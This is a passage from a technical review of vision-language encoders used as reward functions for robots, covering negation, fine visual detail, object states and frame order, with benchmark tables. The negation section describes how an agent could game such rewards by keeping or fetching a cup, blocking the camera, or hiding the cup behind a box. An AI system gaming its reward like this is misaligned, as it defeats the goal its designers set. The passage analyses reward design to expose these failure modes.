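| Negated captions and four-way questions | 51.9 | 54.4 |

About two thirds of the best gain in search came from fine-tuning on the original captions, so most of that gain had little to do with negation. The gain on the four-caption task is more convincing, but the largest improvement came from training on questions in the same format as the test, and the model still got nearly half of the test questions wrong.

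Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, argue that the search scores are unreliable because many images can fit "a kitchen with no person in sight", but NegBench counts only one as correct. Instead, they had a generative vision-language model judge whether the top result showed the right scene and whether it contained the forbidden object.

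| Encoder | Right scene (%) | Right scene, object absent (%) | Second as a share of first (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP tuned on negated captions | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

Sammani and colleagues call NegCLIP the clear winner. The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests that it does better almost entirely because it finds the right scene more often. When the original CLIP found the right scene, the forbidden object was already absent 85% of the time, probably because most pictures of a given scene don't contain it. On 900 shorter queries with a single negation, tuning on negated captions helped more, raising the share of fully correct results from 44.9% to 53.1%.

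None of this is very close to a robot's situation, where the scene stays the same and only the cup is added or removed. But Alhamoud and colleagues also created 10,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ in whether one object is present. On these, adding a negation to the query lowered NegCLIP's search accuracy by 23 points. ConCLIP, an encoder trained specifically on negation, lost 18 points. They also found that ConCLIP gives nearly all negated captions the same vector, whatever object they negate, which would make it useless for telling "no cup" from "no plate".

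Newer methods need less data. In *HANCLIP*, Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three CLIP-style encoders on 20,000 examples and report average gains of more than 17% in search with negation, but only about 4.4% on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice gain is more informative here because search scores can rise for reasons unrelated to negation.

Sammani and colleagues tried to avoid fine-tuning. At one layer of CLIP's text encoder, a linear classifier could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. Pushing the text representations in the classifier's direction raised the share of fully correct results on the short queries to 54.3%. However, the classifier may reach its accuracy just by detecting words like "no" and "without". A reward also needs the encoder to connect those words to the right object.

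### Clearing the table lowers the reward

The table below gives invented scores for four pictures that a robot's camera might take. The goal is "a table with no cup". The last two columns show a fix that subtracts some or all of the similarity to "a cup".

| Picture | "A table with no cup" | "An empty table" | "A cup" | Goal minus half of "a cup" | Goal minus all of "a cup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
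| Cup on the table | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.155 | 0.02 |
| Nothing on the table | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.165 | 0.07 |
| Only a plate on the table | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.07 |
| Robot's arm blocks the view | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.140 | 0.08 |

With the plain goal sentence, removing the cup lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.26. Suppose 60 steps are left and clearing the table takes 10. The agent earns 60 × 0.29 = 17.4 if it leaves the cup and 10 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.26 = 15.9 if it removes it. If the table starts empty, the agent gains by fetching a cup.

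Contrastive encoders for sound show the same pattern. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that queries excluding a sound still matched clips containing that sound more closely than clips without it, though by a smaller margin than queries asking for the sound.

### Rewording the goal

"An empty table" describes the same result without a negation. With this description, the cleared table in the example ranks above the table with the cup, and captions probably mention empty tables more often than tables with no cup.

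But the new sentence describes a different goal. A table with only a plate on it meets the original goal, yet it scores 0.23, less than the 0.24 for leaving the cup. An agent that can't move the plate would have no reason to remove the cup. Rewording works best when the positive phrase means the same thing, such as "a plain shirt" for "a shirt with no logos". A goal like "the gripper is not touching the vase" may have no natural positive phrase.

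### Subtracting the cup

Subtraction uses something CLIP does well, which is recognising whether a common object is present. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the second sentence, the reward is

$$R = S(\text{a table with no cup}) - \lambda\, S(\text{a cup})$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, both pictures that meet the goal score higher than the other two. If $\lambda$ is below 0.375, the picture of the cup on the table still scores higher than the picture of the cleared table. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.86, the robot scores higher by blocking the camera, because a picture that shows neither table nor cup has very little similarity to "a cup". Some scenes may have no suitable range, and the experimenter can find one only by scoring pictures of success, failure and likely ways of cheating.

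Subtraction also fails when the forbidden thing is not simply an object. Suppose the goal is "no cup on the saucer" and there are other cups on the table. The similarity to "a cup" hardly changes when the robot moves the cup off the saucer, and subtracting the similarity to "a cup on the saucer" instead brings back the problem with relations. Subtraction also rewards hiding the cup behind a cereal box as much as putting it away.

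Kang and colleagues extend their case against a single shared space to negation, which would seem to rule out such repairs, but one of their conditions is stricter than a reward needs. It requires "no cup" and "no dog" to be more similar to each other than "cup" and "dog" are. Giving "no cup" the opposite vector to "cup" fails that condition but still ranks pictures without cups above pictures with them.

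A program can also handle the negation itself by asking a generative vision-language model "is there a cup on the table?" and giving the reward when the answer is no. Sammani and colleagues used questions of this kind for their judge. Putting the negation in the question is riskier. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *NegVQA* that 20 such models did much worse on negated questions than on the originals, although newer models may have improved.

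### No cup now, or no cup ever

All these repairs assume that the final image is enough to judge whether the goal was met. A ban that applies throughout the episode, such as "never put a cup on the table", requires memory of earlier steps, which a reward machine, for example, can provide.

Such a ban also needs a much more reliable detector, because the agent can lose the rest of its reward after one false alarm. If a detector wrongly reports a cup in 1% of frames, and the errors are independent, an agent that obeys the ban has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps. Neighbouring frames tend to share their errors, so the real chance would probably be lower.

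## Why are small visual differences missed?

An image-text matching reward can fail when success and failure look too similar, even if the goal involves no counting, negation or relation between objects. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel from a one-sentence goal but never learned to cross its arms, although both are simple poses of a single body.

### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses, starting with the first goal sentence they wrote for each. They trained with four random seeds per pose, took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward, and recorded 100 episodes of it.

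| Pose | What the robot had to do | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kneeling | Keep both knees on the floor without losing balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Sit with knees on the floor facing out, feet facing in | 100% |
| Standing up | Stand without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Stand with both arms up | 100% |
| Side splits | Sit on the floor with legs stretched out | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Stand with both hands on the hips, not the chest | 64% |
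| Arms crossed | Stand with arms crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | Balance with only one foot on the floor | 0% |

An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. One author watched the videos and judged whether each robot held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. Rocamonde and colleagues call this protocol very basic and possibly biased, and they published the videos so others could check. A stricter rater would probably still give the zeros and the perfect scores. The 64% is less certain, because it depends on telling hips from chest in a video. Each rate also describes one selected policy, so 100% doesn't mean all four training runs succeeded.

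Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. Raised arms also differ from standing only in the arms, but they change the robot's outline much more. An informal comparison in *PoseScript* (2022), a project that links body poses to written descriptions, fits this explanation. CLIP worked well for "person sitting" and raised arms but failed on more detailed descriptions of a pose.

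The simulated robot may have failed to stand on one leg for a different reason. It has round feet, and Rocamonde and colleagues think balancing on one of them may be very hard or even impossible. If so, we can't conclude anything about CLIP from the 0% success rate.

All of these explanations are conjectures. The agent may also have failed to cross its arms because it never found the pose during training. An experimenter could test this by posing the simulated body with crossed arms by hand and comparing its score with that of ordinary standing. If crossed arms scored clearly higher, the encoder would not be the problem. Rewording the sentences and tuning the training did not greatly improve the results on the three failed poses. Increasing the strength of the baseline sentence made them worse.

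### The same pose with different textures and encoders

Kneeling didn't always work either. The success rate was 36% in the original simulator, where the camera follows the robot. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised it to 91%, and also using a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't report results for the new camera with the old colours, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

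The colours affected the result even though they don't change what counts as kneeling. The robot's knees were on the floor in both versions, and a person could presumably see that. CLIP learned from web images, most of which look unlike a crudely coloured simulator. The same thing happened in MountainCar, where agents failed with the default drawing of the hill but reached 100% success with realistic textures at most settings of the baseline method.

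Encoder size had an even larger effect. Rocamonde and colleagues compared RN50, an early CLIP model from OpenAI, with three OpenCLIP models, which from smallest to largest are ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. The robot learned to kneel with 100% success using the largest model and had 0% success with the other three. Each result comes from two random seeds. RN50 also differs from the others in design and training data, so the three OpenCLIP models give a better comparison of size. Rocamonde and colleagues write that they could learn their successful humanoid poses only with the largest model, but their experiment on size tested only kneeling.

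### Why the distance improved smoothly while success jumped

The same four encoders improved gradually on the EPIC distance described earlier, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the human labels. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, ignores differences between rewards that can't affect which policy is best.

For a yes-or-no goal, the correlation has a simple form. Let $p$ be the share of images that show the goal, $m_1$ the average score of those images, $m_0$ the average score of the rest, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the scores. Then

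$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma}$$

So the distance falls as the gap between the two averages grows relative to the spread of the scores. An agent, however, looks for the single pose that scores highest, regardless of the averages.

In the invented example below, half the images show kneeling, $\sigma$ is 0.02, and all kneeling images get the same score. The other images score 0.240 on average, but the robot can hold an odd crouch that scores 0.270 with every encoder.

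| Encoder | Kneeling score | EPIC distance | Pose with the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 0.248 | 0.63 | Crouch |
| Second | 0.256 | 0.55 | Crouch |
| Third | 0.264 | 0.45 | Crouch |
| Largest | 0.272 | 0.32 | Kneeling |

The kneeling score rises by the same amount each time, and the distance falls steadily. The agent's behaviour changes only once, when kneeling outscores the crouch. The distance doesn't show when this will happen, because that depends on how the best wrong pose scores. Rocamonde and colleagues likewise found it hard to predict at what size an agent would start to succeed.

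The choice of images also makes the prediction harder. Rocamonde and colleagues labelled images from the training run with the highest reward under the largest encoder, so these images may not include the wrong poses that an agent trained with a smaller encoder would prefer.

### How much of the picture is a peg?

Kneeling moves much of the robot's body, so the image contains plenty of evidence, but other goals depend on a few pixels. The peg in the insertion task from *Reward-Zero* is about 2 cm across and about 7 pixels wide in the image CLIP receives, so each pixel spans roughly 3 mm. If the peg is 2 mm short of fully inserted, the difference is smaller than a pixel, and even a perfect encoder might not detect it.

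The encoder then divides the image into square *patches* and turns each patch into a vector. *Reward-Zero* used a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, where 32 is the width of a patch in pixels. An image 224 pixels wide has 7 patches per side (224 ÷ 32), or 49 in total, and the whole peg can lie inside one of them.

The table compares three patch sizes, treating the peg as a 7-by-7-pixel square. The last column gives the chance that a 7-pixel length falls inside a single patch if every position along the grid is equally likely.

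| Patch width | Patches in the image | Colour values per patch | Share of a patch the peg fills | Chance of fitting in one patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 3,072 | 5% | 81% |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 768 | 19% | 63% |
| 14 pixels | 256 | 588 | 25% | 57% |

Even when the peg lies inside one patch, a small movement can change the patch's vector, because the encoder receives all the patch's colour values. But ViT-B/32 compresses those 3,072 values into a vector of 768 numbers, which can lose information, and the peg covers only 5% of the patch. With 16-pixel patches, the vector has as many numbers as the patch has colour values, so this first step needn't lose any.

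Smaller patches should therefore help. *Reward-Zero* suggests them for tasks with small objects but doesn't test them. They don't recover detail missing from the 224-pixel image, and they aren't sufficient by themselves, because all three OpenCLIP models in the kneeling experiment had 14-pixel patches and two of the models failed.

A larger input image helps with both problems if the camera or simulator supplies the extra detail. At 384 pixels, the peg would be 12 pixels wide. Enlarging a 224-pixel image would only spread the same information over more patches. If the experimenter knows where the hole is, cropping a high-resolution frame around it takes less compute than processing the whole scene at that resolution.

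### Different pictures with nearly the same vector

Even large, obvious differences can have little effect on CLIP's vector. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. In one pair, the main visible difference was which way a dog was facing. People answered 95.7% of simple questions about the pairs correctly, so the differences were easy to see.

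A similarity of 0.95 doesn't make a correct reward impossible. If two images have vectors of length one with cosine $c$, their scores for the same sentence can differ by up to

$$\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

At $c = 0.95$ this is about 0.32, far more than the gaps in the earlier drawer and stacking examples. But the scores differ that much only if the difference between the image vectors points exactly along the sentence vector. CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces vectors of 768 numbers, so if the difference pointed in a random direction, the scores would typically differ by about 0.01, which is small enough for a change in lighting or background to hide.

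Tong and colleagues therefore also tested whether encoders could match such pairs to descriptions. They sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, colour, viewpoint and the state of an object, with 15 pairs of each. A model got a pair right only if it matched both descriptions to the right images. Choosing one of the two images at random for each description would give a score of 25%.

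| Encoder | Image width | All kinds (%) | State of an object (%) | Orientation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 336 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 224 | 37.8 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| SigLIP | 384 | 37.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| DFN | 224 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 20.0 |
| DFN | 378 | 34.8 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| EVA02, 5 billion parameters | 224 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 13.3 |

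Higher resolution barely changed the scores of CLIP and SigLIP, and it slightly lowered the score of DFN, a CLIP-style encoder trained on filtered web data. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) repeated the comparison for CLIP and got 18.5% and 20.0%. The small effect makes sense if most of the differences were already large enough to see at 224 pixels. For example, the direction a dog faces affects much of the picture, but captions seldom mention it.

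Greater size didn't reliably help either, since the largest encoder in the table was not the best. Tong and colleagues conclude that more parameters and data help with only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because SigLIP and DFN also got 53% on viewpoint at 224 pixels, compared with 13% for CLIP. The results for single kinds are imprecise, though, because each kind has only 15 pairs and one pair counts for almost 7 percentage points.

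The choice of pairs also affects the comparison. Tong and colleagues chose pairs that CLIP ViT-L/14 confused, so that model was likely to score low. Other encoders have their own blind spots, which this search would miss. The benchmark proves that CLIP ViT-L/14 has blind spots and shows that other encoders share many of them, but it can't show how often they occur in a robot's camera images.

### Whole apples and sliced apples

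Object states are closer to what a robot has to achieve. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested encoders on 25,735 frames from instructional videos, showing things like whole and sliced apples. For each frame, the encoder chose among ten captions, which included the same object in other states. CLIP named the right object 92% of the time but the right state only 61% of the time. The collection has only about two states per object, so a model that recognised the object and guessed its state would be right roughly 45% of the time.

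When some of the wrong captions were close paraphrases of the wrong state, CLIP's accuracy fell to 41%. However, these captions mix visual and linguistic difficulties. For example, CLIP may get "chocolate that is not melted" wrong because of the negation, not because it can't recognise melted chocolate.

Newman and colleagues also tried cropping the image to the object. The table shows how often each encoder got the state right on 1,736 frames with hand-drawn boxes.

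| Encoder | Whole image (%) | Cropped (%) | Whole image, paraphrases (%) | Cropped, paraphrases (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 65.5 | 64.2 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| SigLIP | 79.1 | 78.9 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| FLAVA | 61.4 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 68.6 |

Cropping made almost no difference to CLIP and SigLIP, which suggests that an object's size in the image was not their main problem. Size could still be the problem for a small object such as a peg, since people who film cooking instructions tend to show the food close up. FLAVA compares text with individual patches as well as whole images, and Newman and colleagues think this explains its advantage with the paraphrases. But FLAVA may just handle their wording better, since it did worse than SigLIP with the ordinary captions.

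Some states are easier to recover than these results suggest. *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model* (2024) used CLIP to tell whether a transparent door was open, whether a tap was running and whether a kitchen was clean. The method scores the image against several sentences and searches for the best weight $w_i$ for each. Because the score is a dot product,

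$$\sum_i w_i\,(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{g}_i\Big) \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

so the weighted sentences act like a single new sentence vector. If the new vector separates open doors from closed ones, the image vector must have contained the difference all along, and the original sentence simply pointed in the wrong direction. One way of choosing the weights is to maximise the difference between the average scores of the two states, the same difference that appears in the formula for $\rho$. The experimenter needs example images of both states, which is more work than writing a sentence but much less than training an encoder. The method recognises a door that is already open or closed, and that is an easier test than withstanding an agent that searches for high scores.

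### Do newer encoders remove the problem?

Several groups have retrained CLIP to capture more visual detail. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports gains on Tong and colleagues' pairs for several encoders, including SigLIP. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that training CLIP's image vectors to resemble DINOv2's also improved its results on the pairs. That gain should be discounted somewhat, because Tong and colleagues used DINOv2 to choose the pairs, which gives an advantage to encoders that imitate it.

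The improvements are not always large. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used DINOv2 as a teacher in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, and their version of CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 24.2%, still about the level of random guessing. Fine detail was not their main aim, and they note that methods based on image generators do better at it.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) is a more thorough redesign that keeps the matching of images with captions and adds several training tasks. A text decoder learned to describe marked regions of an image and to locate a region from its description. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learned to match partial views to the full image and to predict the features of hidden patches. Some versions accept images of 512 by 512 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

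Much of this training is meant to improve *dense features*, the separate vectors for each patch. The basic image-text matching reward doesn't use them, so a detail that is clear in one patch may hardly affect the score. Published scores for SigLIP 2 on confusable pairs, body poses or object states are hard to find. The closest evidence is the robot-arm test by Roy and colleagues, where SigLIP 2 without further training did no better than chance at picking which of two moments was closer to the goal.

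Models that do use the patch vectors provide clearer evidence about resolution. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) connected different encoders to the same language model and tested the combined models on questions about images.

| Encoder | Image width | Questions about documents | General questions about photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
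| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 14.2 | 61.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 224 | 15.7 | 66.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 384 | 24.6 | 67.9 |

For documents, where the answer is often in small print, the newer encoder helped little until it also received a larger image. For photographs, the newer encoder helped, and the larger image added only one point. Judging whether a robot has inserted a peg is probably more like the document task, while judging whether it has crossed its arms is probably more like the photograph task.

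Encoders built for fine detail often get their best results by using features from part of an image. *FG-CLIP* (2025) distinguishes very similar descriptions of an object by comparing the text with features from the object's region. *β-CLIP* (2025) reports large gains over CLIP on the same kind of test, also using features from inside a box around the object. A reward could do this too, but it would need a box in every frame, and a robot's own hand often covers the object at the moment that matters. These gains therefore don't automatically carry over to a score for the whole image.

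Generative vision-language models also process many patch vectors, but they can still miss small changes. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests this with 404 pairs of frames that annotators selected from first-person videos, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. For each pair, a model had to choose the right description for each image, the right image for each description, and the right account of the change. Random answers would get all five right for 1.6% of the pairs, and most of the open-weight models did no better. A model with 80% accuracy on each answer would do so for about 33% of the pairs if its errors were independent.

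Ukai and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, the best open-weight model, on 13 million descriptions of states and changes, which made it about as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones, which may be considerably better at telling a half-open door from an open one.

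## Does scoring video instead of single frames capture motion and order?

A video contains the motion and the order of steps that a single frame leaves out, but a score computed from the video doesn't have to depend on either. Researchers have tried averaging the frames, encoding two frames together, encoding a whole clip, and asking a generative vision-language model what happened.

### Averaging the frames

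The simplest way to score a video with CLIP is to encode some of its frames separately, average their vectors, and compare the average with the goal sentence. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling them or playing the video backwards doesn't change the score.

Averaging does differ slightly from adding up single-frame rewards. Suppose every frame vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ and the sentence vector $\mathbf{g}$ have length one. The score of a video with $T$ frames is then

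$$\frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}}}{\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{x}_t$$

Averaging slightly favours videos whose frames differ, because differences between frames shorten the average vector, and dividing by a smaller length raises the score. In the earlier example of running, the four poses of a stride scored 0.265 on average, and holding the best pose scored 0.30. If each pair of poses has a cosine similarity of $c$, the average vector has length $\sqrt{(1+3c)/4}$, and running scores higher than holding the best pose only if $c$ is below about 0.71. Pictures of the same robot a fraction of a second apart are probably much more alike than that, so holding the best pose would still score higher.

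### Two frames at a time

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) gave the encoder two pictures, one from before each action and one from after it. Dang and Edelkamp split each task by hand into a list of motions. The list for opening a drawer was reach the handle, hook it, pull the drawer, and the final state "drawer is opened". The encoder compares the pair of pictures with every description and picks the best match. If that match is item $I$ in the task's list of $n$, the reward is $I/n$, so the possible rewards for the drawer task are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the match is a motion outside the list, the reward is zero.

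CLIP's image encoder expects one picture with three colour channels, and two pictures have six. Dang and Edelkamp copied the weights of the first layer for the second picture and halved both copies. If $W$ stands for the original weights, and $o$ and $o'$ for the pictures before and after, the layer computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Wo + \tfrac{1}{2}Wo' = W\left(\frac{o + o'}{2}\right)$$

Before any fine-tuning, the encoder therefore processes the two pictures blended into one, and swapping them does not change the output. The encoder can only learn to tell pulling from pushing through fine-tuning. Dang and Edelkamp used 100,000 labelled examples per task, collected from skilled, half-trained and random policies so that the data included many wrong motions.

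On six Meta-World tasks, agents did better with this reward than with the simulator's default reward or with a CLIP model fine-tuned to match single images to the goal. The comparison doesn't show how much the second picture contributed, because the single-image reward also lacked the list of intermediate motions. Encoder errors sometimes made agents do much worse than they did with the same reward computed from the simulator's exact positions.

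The rising rewards encourage the right order only where the steps are already physically impossible in any other order. For example, a robot can't pull a drawer by a handle it hasn't hooked. But suppose the list for the lettuce task is "wash the lettuce", "chop the lettuce" and "chopped lettuce is in the bowl", with rewards of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A robot that skips the washing gets the higher rewards sooner.

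### Scoring the whole clip

Sontakke and colleagues used S3D for their end-of-episode reward. S3D is a video encoder trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text descriptions. It receives 32 frames from each episode.

Sontakke and colleagues tested three text goals in Meta-World: "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" (for a door-closing task) and "robot pushing red button". Agents trained without any task reward completed these tasks. When evaluated, they earned more than twice as much task reward as agents trained with two imitation-learning methods that had one demonstration each. Agents only partly succeeded at two harder tasks, pushing a coffee cup and opening a tap, until they also had a demonstration to learn from. The researchers chose the best saved policy by its true task reward, which someone with only a text description of the goal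 couldn't do.

It's less clear that these results depend on motion. When Sontakke and colleagues scored only the last frame with CLIP, agents did very poorly, which they suggest is because CLIP has no information about movement. But a closed drawer is visible in the last frame, so the lack of movement information can't be the whole explanation. S3D was also trained on different data, full of people handling objects, so the experiment changed both the input and the training data.

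Their experiments with a demonstration video as the goal provide better evidence. In one, the demonstrator opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained robot missed the handle but made the same twirl, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. S3D's video vectors evidently contain some information about how an arm moves.

The model could capture that movement without its sentence vectors connecting to it. Sontakke and colleagues compared text descriptions with videos from several tasks, and the correct description tracked the true reward best for each task. Recognising the objects could be enough to produce that result. A stricter test would compare "robot closing green drawer" with "robot opening green drawer" on the same video.

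### Testing order directly

Wybitul and colleagues built the ViSTa dataset to test recognising objects separately from understanding what happens to them. It has eight levels, set by the number of actions in the video. More than 3,000 of the videos come from a simulated home, more than 900 from the real world, and 53 from Minecraft. One of the researchers checked that a person could get every real-world task right.

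Each model scored a video against several candidate descriptions, and the description with the highest score counted as its answer. CLIP averaged across 32 frames. ViCLIP, a smaller encoder trained on video, processed 8 frames together. GPT-4o, a generative model from 2024, received 16 frames, described them one by one, wrote a summary, and rated how well the summary fitted each candidate description.

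| Test | What differs between descriptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | Picking up an apple or a hammer | All three models did well |
| Object states | An open or a closed drawer | CLIP and ViCLIP did worse than on objects |
| Single actions | Heating a banana, or putting it in the microwave without turning it on | CLIP and ViCLIP did poorly, and GPT-4o struggled with complex actions such as heating |
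| Several actions, general | Which actions happen, and with which objects | CLIP and GPT-4o did about as well with eight actions as with two |
| Several actions, order only | The order of the same actions | CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat the baseline, and GPT-4o ended at about half its initial score |

The last two rows differ because of how the tests work. A general test has nine videos, a base video and eight variants that share some or none of its opening steps. If the base video shows someone opening a drawer and taking out a banana, and a variant shows them taking out a fork, a model only has to recognise the banana to tell them apart. Averaged frames are enough for this. More frames helped CLIP, probably because each one is another chance to show an object that distinguishes the videos. CLIP also did much better than ViCLIP when both had 8 frames, even though only ViCLIP processes frames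 as a video. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's larger size.

In an order test, no object gives away the answer, because from level 3 upwards each test has three videos of the same actions in different orders. Wybitul and colleagues used macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each description and averages them. By the usual formula, their baseline, which gives the same answer for all three videos, scores about 0.17, while random guessing averages about 0.27. A model could therefore beat the baseline by guessing, and CLIP and ViCLIP may have done no better than that.

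GPT-4o did better, perhaps because it had first turned the frames into a written list, and finding the order of steps in a list is mostly reading. Its score began to drop after four actions. Some of that drop could come from having too few frames. Sixteen frames provide eight per action when there are two actions, but only two per action when there are eight, so a quick action such as flicking a switch could happen between frames. The result is also weak evidence about today's strongest models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o.

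Wybitul and colleagues also adjusted the raw scores, which greatly improved performance. They converted each video's scores into shares across the competing descriptions, then standardised the shares across the videos. A reward could use this adjustment too, but only if the experimenter described the plausible wrong orderings in advance.

### A loss that is the same in reverse

Training on videos of actions might make CLIP sensitive to order even without changing its input. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on first-person kitchen videos in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*. They objected to earlier methods that treat late frames as the goal, because a clip may continue after the action ends. Their loss has no goal frame and instead trains CLIP to score nearby frames more alike than distant ones.

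Write $s_i$ for the score of frame $i$ with the caption. For frame $i$ and another frame $j$, the loss is

$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(-|s_i - s_j|)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-|s_i - s_k|)}$$

where the sum covers every frame $k$ at least as far from $i$ in time as $j$ is. The loss is small when the score of frame $j$ is close to that of frame $i$ and the scores of more distant frames are further away. A second loss pulls each frame's vector towards the straight line between the vectors of an earlier and a later frame, which makes the score change smoothly.

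Both losses depend on how far apart two frames are but not on which comes first. Frames scoring 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30 have the same loss as frames scoring 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24. Training therefore pushes the score to move steadily in one direction but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls during "open cupboard". The direction has to come from what CLIP had already learned about the words.

The guarantee in the title also needs a qualification. The theorem requires the gaps between a frame's score and the scores of other frames to differ by more than 1 whenever those other frames lie at different distances in time. Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so the ten frames Zhang and colleagues sampled from each video can't meet this condition unless the scores are stretched first, for example by dividing them by a small temperature.

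Zhang and colleagues tested their score on clips in which a person or a robot performs an action and then its opposite. The score rose during the action named in the instruction and fell during the opposite one. In another clip, a cupboard opened and other actions followed. Zhang and colleagues' score peaked when the cupboard was open, while the scores from two earlier methods, R3M and DecisionNCE, kept rising. These results are a few example curves, without accuracy figures.

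The reward could also produce these curves without detecting motion. It is still the cosine similarity between one frame and the sentence, so a score that measured how open the cupboard looks would rise and fall in the same way. Scoring one frame is enough for opening and closing, because they end in different pictures, but it wouldn't be enough for a robot that has to wave twice or stir clockwise.

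The same work also used the new encoder to supply visual input to robots in a simulated kitchen, which learned by imitating demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task, they succeeded 42.6% of the time, against 28.6% with the next best encoder. No agent learned from the score as a reward, so these results don't test the score.

### Changing only the order of the frames

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much larger test. It covers rewards for training video generators, not robots, but the judges face a similar problem in choosing which of two videos better fits a text. In its Temporal Shuffle test, they compare an original video with a copy that contains exactly the same frames in a different order. Li and colleagues made each copy by cutting the original into six segments and rearranging them so that none stayed in place. They used 1,000 videos with a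 lot of motion, because shuffling a nearly still video changes little.

The table compares this test with one in which a weaker generator made the second video from the same text. Random guessing scores 50% on both tests. VideoReward and PickScore are reward models trained on human preferences, and the other two models are general-purpose.

| Judge | Shuffled frames (%) | Weaker generator (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
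| VideoReward | 60.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1 | 82.6 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 89.6 |
| People | 100 | 98 |

VideoReward scored highest of nine reward models on shuffled frames, and six scored 50% or lower. The lowest scores are low partly because ties were counted as wrong, and one model gave both videos the same score 61% of the time. With ties excluded, all nine models score between 43% and 61%.

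PickScore scores frames one at a time, yet it was the best of all the models at spotting the weaker generator. Most of the difference in quality is apparently visible in single frames, so a reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons without using frame order. Li and colleagues found that how the nine reward models ranked on five existing benchmarks, including two meant to test understanding of time, didn't predict how they ranked on shuffled frames.

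A shortage of frames can't explain the failure either. When Li and colleagues increased the number of frames from four to the most each model could take (up to 48), accuracy on shuffled videos rose by an average of only 1.5 points. VideoReward gained 16.9 points and reached 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost more than 6 points each.

### Playing robot videos backwards

Tests of generative judges on robot video rarely measure mistakes about the order of events separately from other mistakes. Lee and colleagues concluded that current models are far worse at rewarding robots than at judging images or text, but their benchmark combines many different kinds of error.

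A test in *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) comes closer. A model estimates progress throughout a robot video, played first forwards and then backwards. The forward score is the value-order correlation described earlier. The reversed video shows the robot undoing its work, so the estimates should fall, and the reverse score is high when they do. On AgiBot, a collection of real-robot recordings, GPT-5.2 scored 90.02 forwards but only 15.91 in reverse. RoboBrain 2.5 scored 87.36 forwards and 87.48 in reverse. Its developers ran the comparison, on the kind of task they had trained it for.

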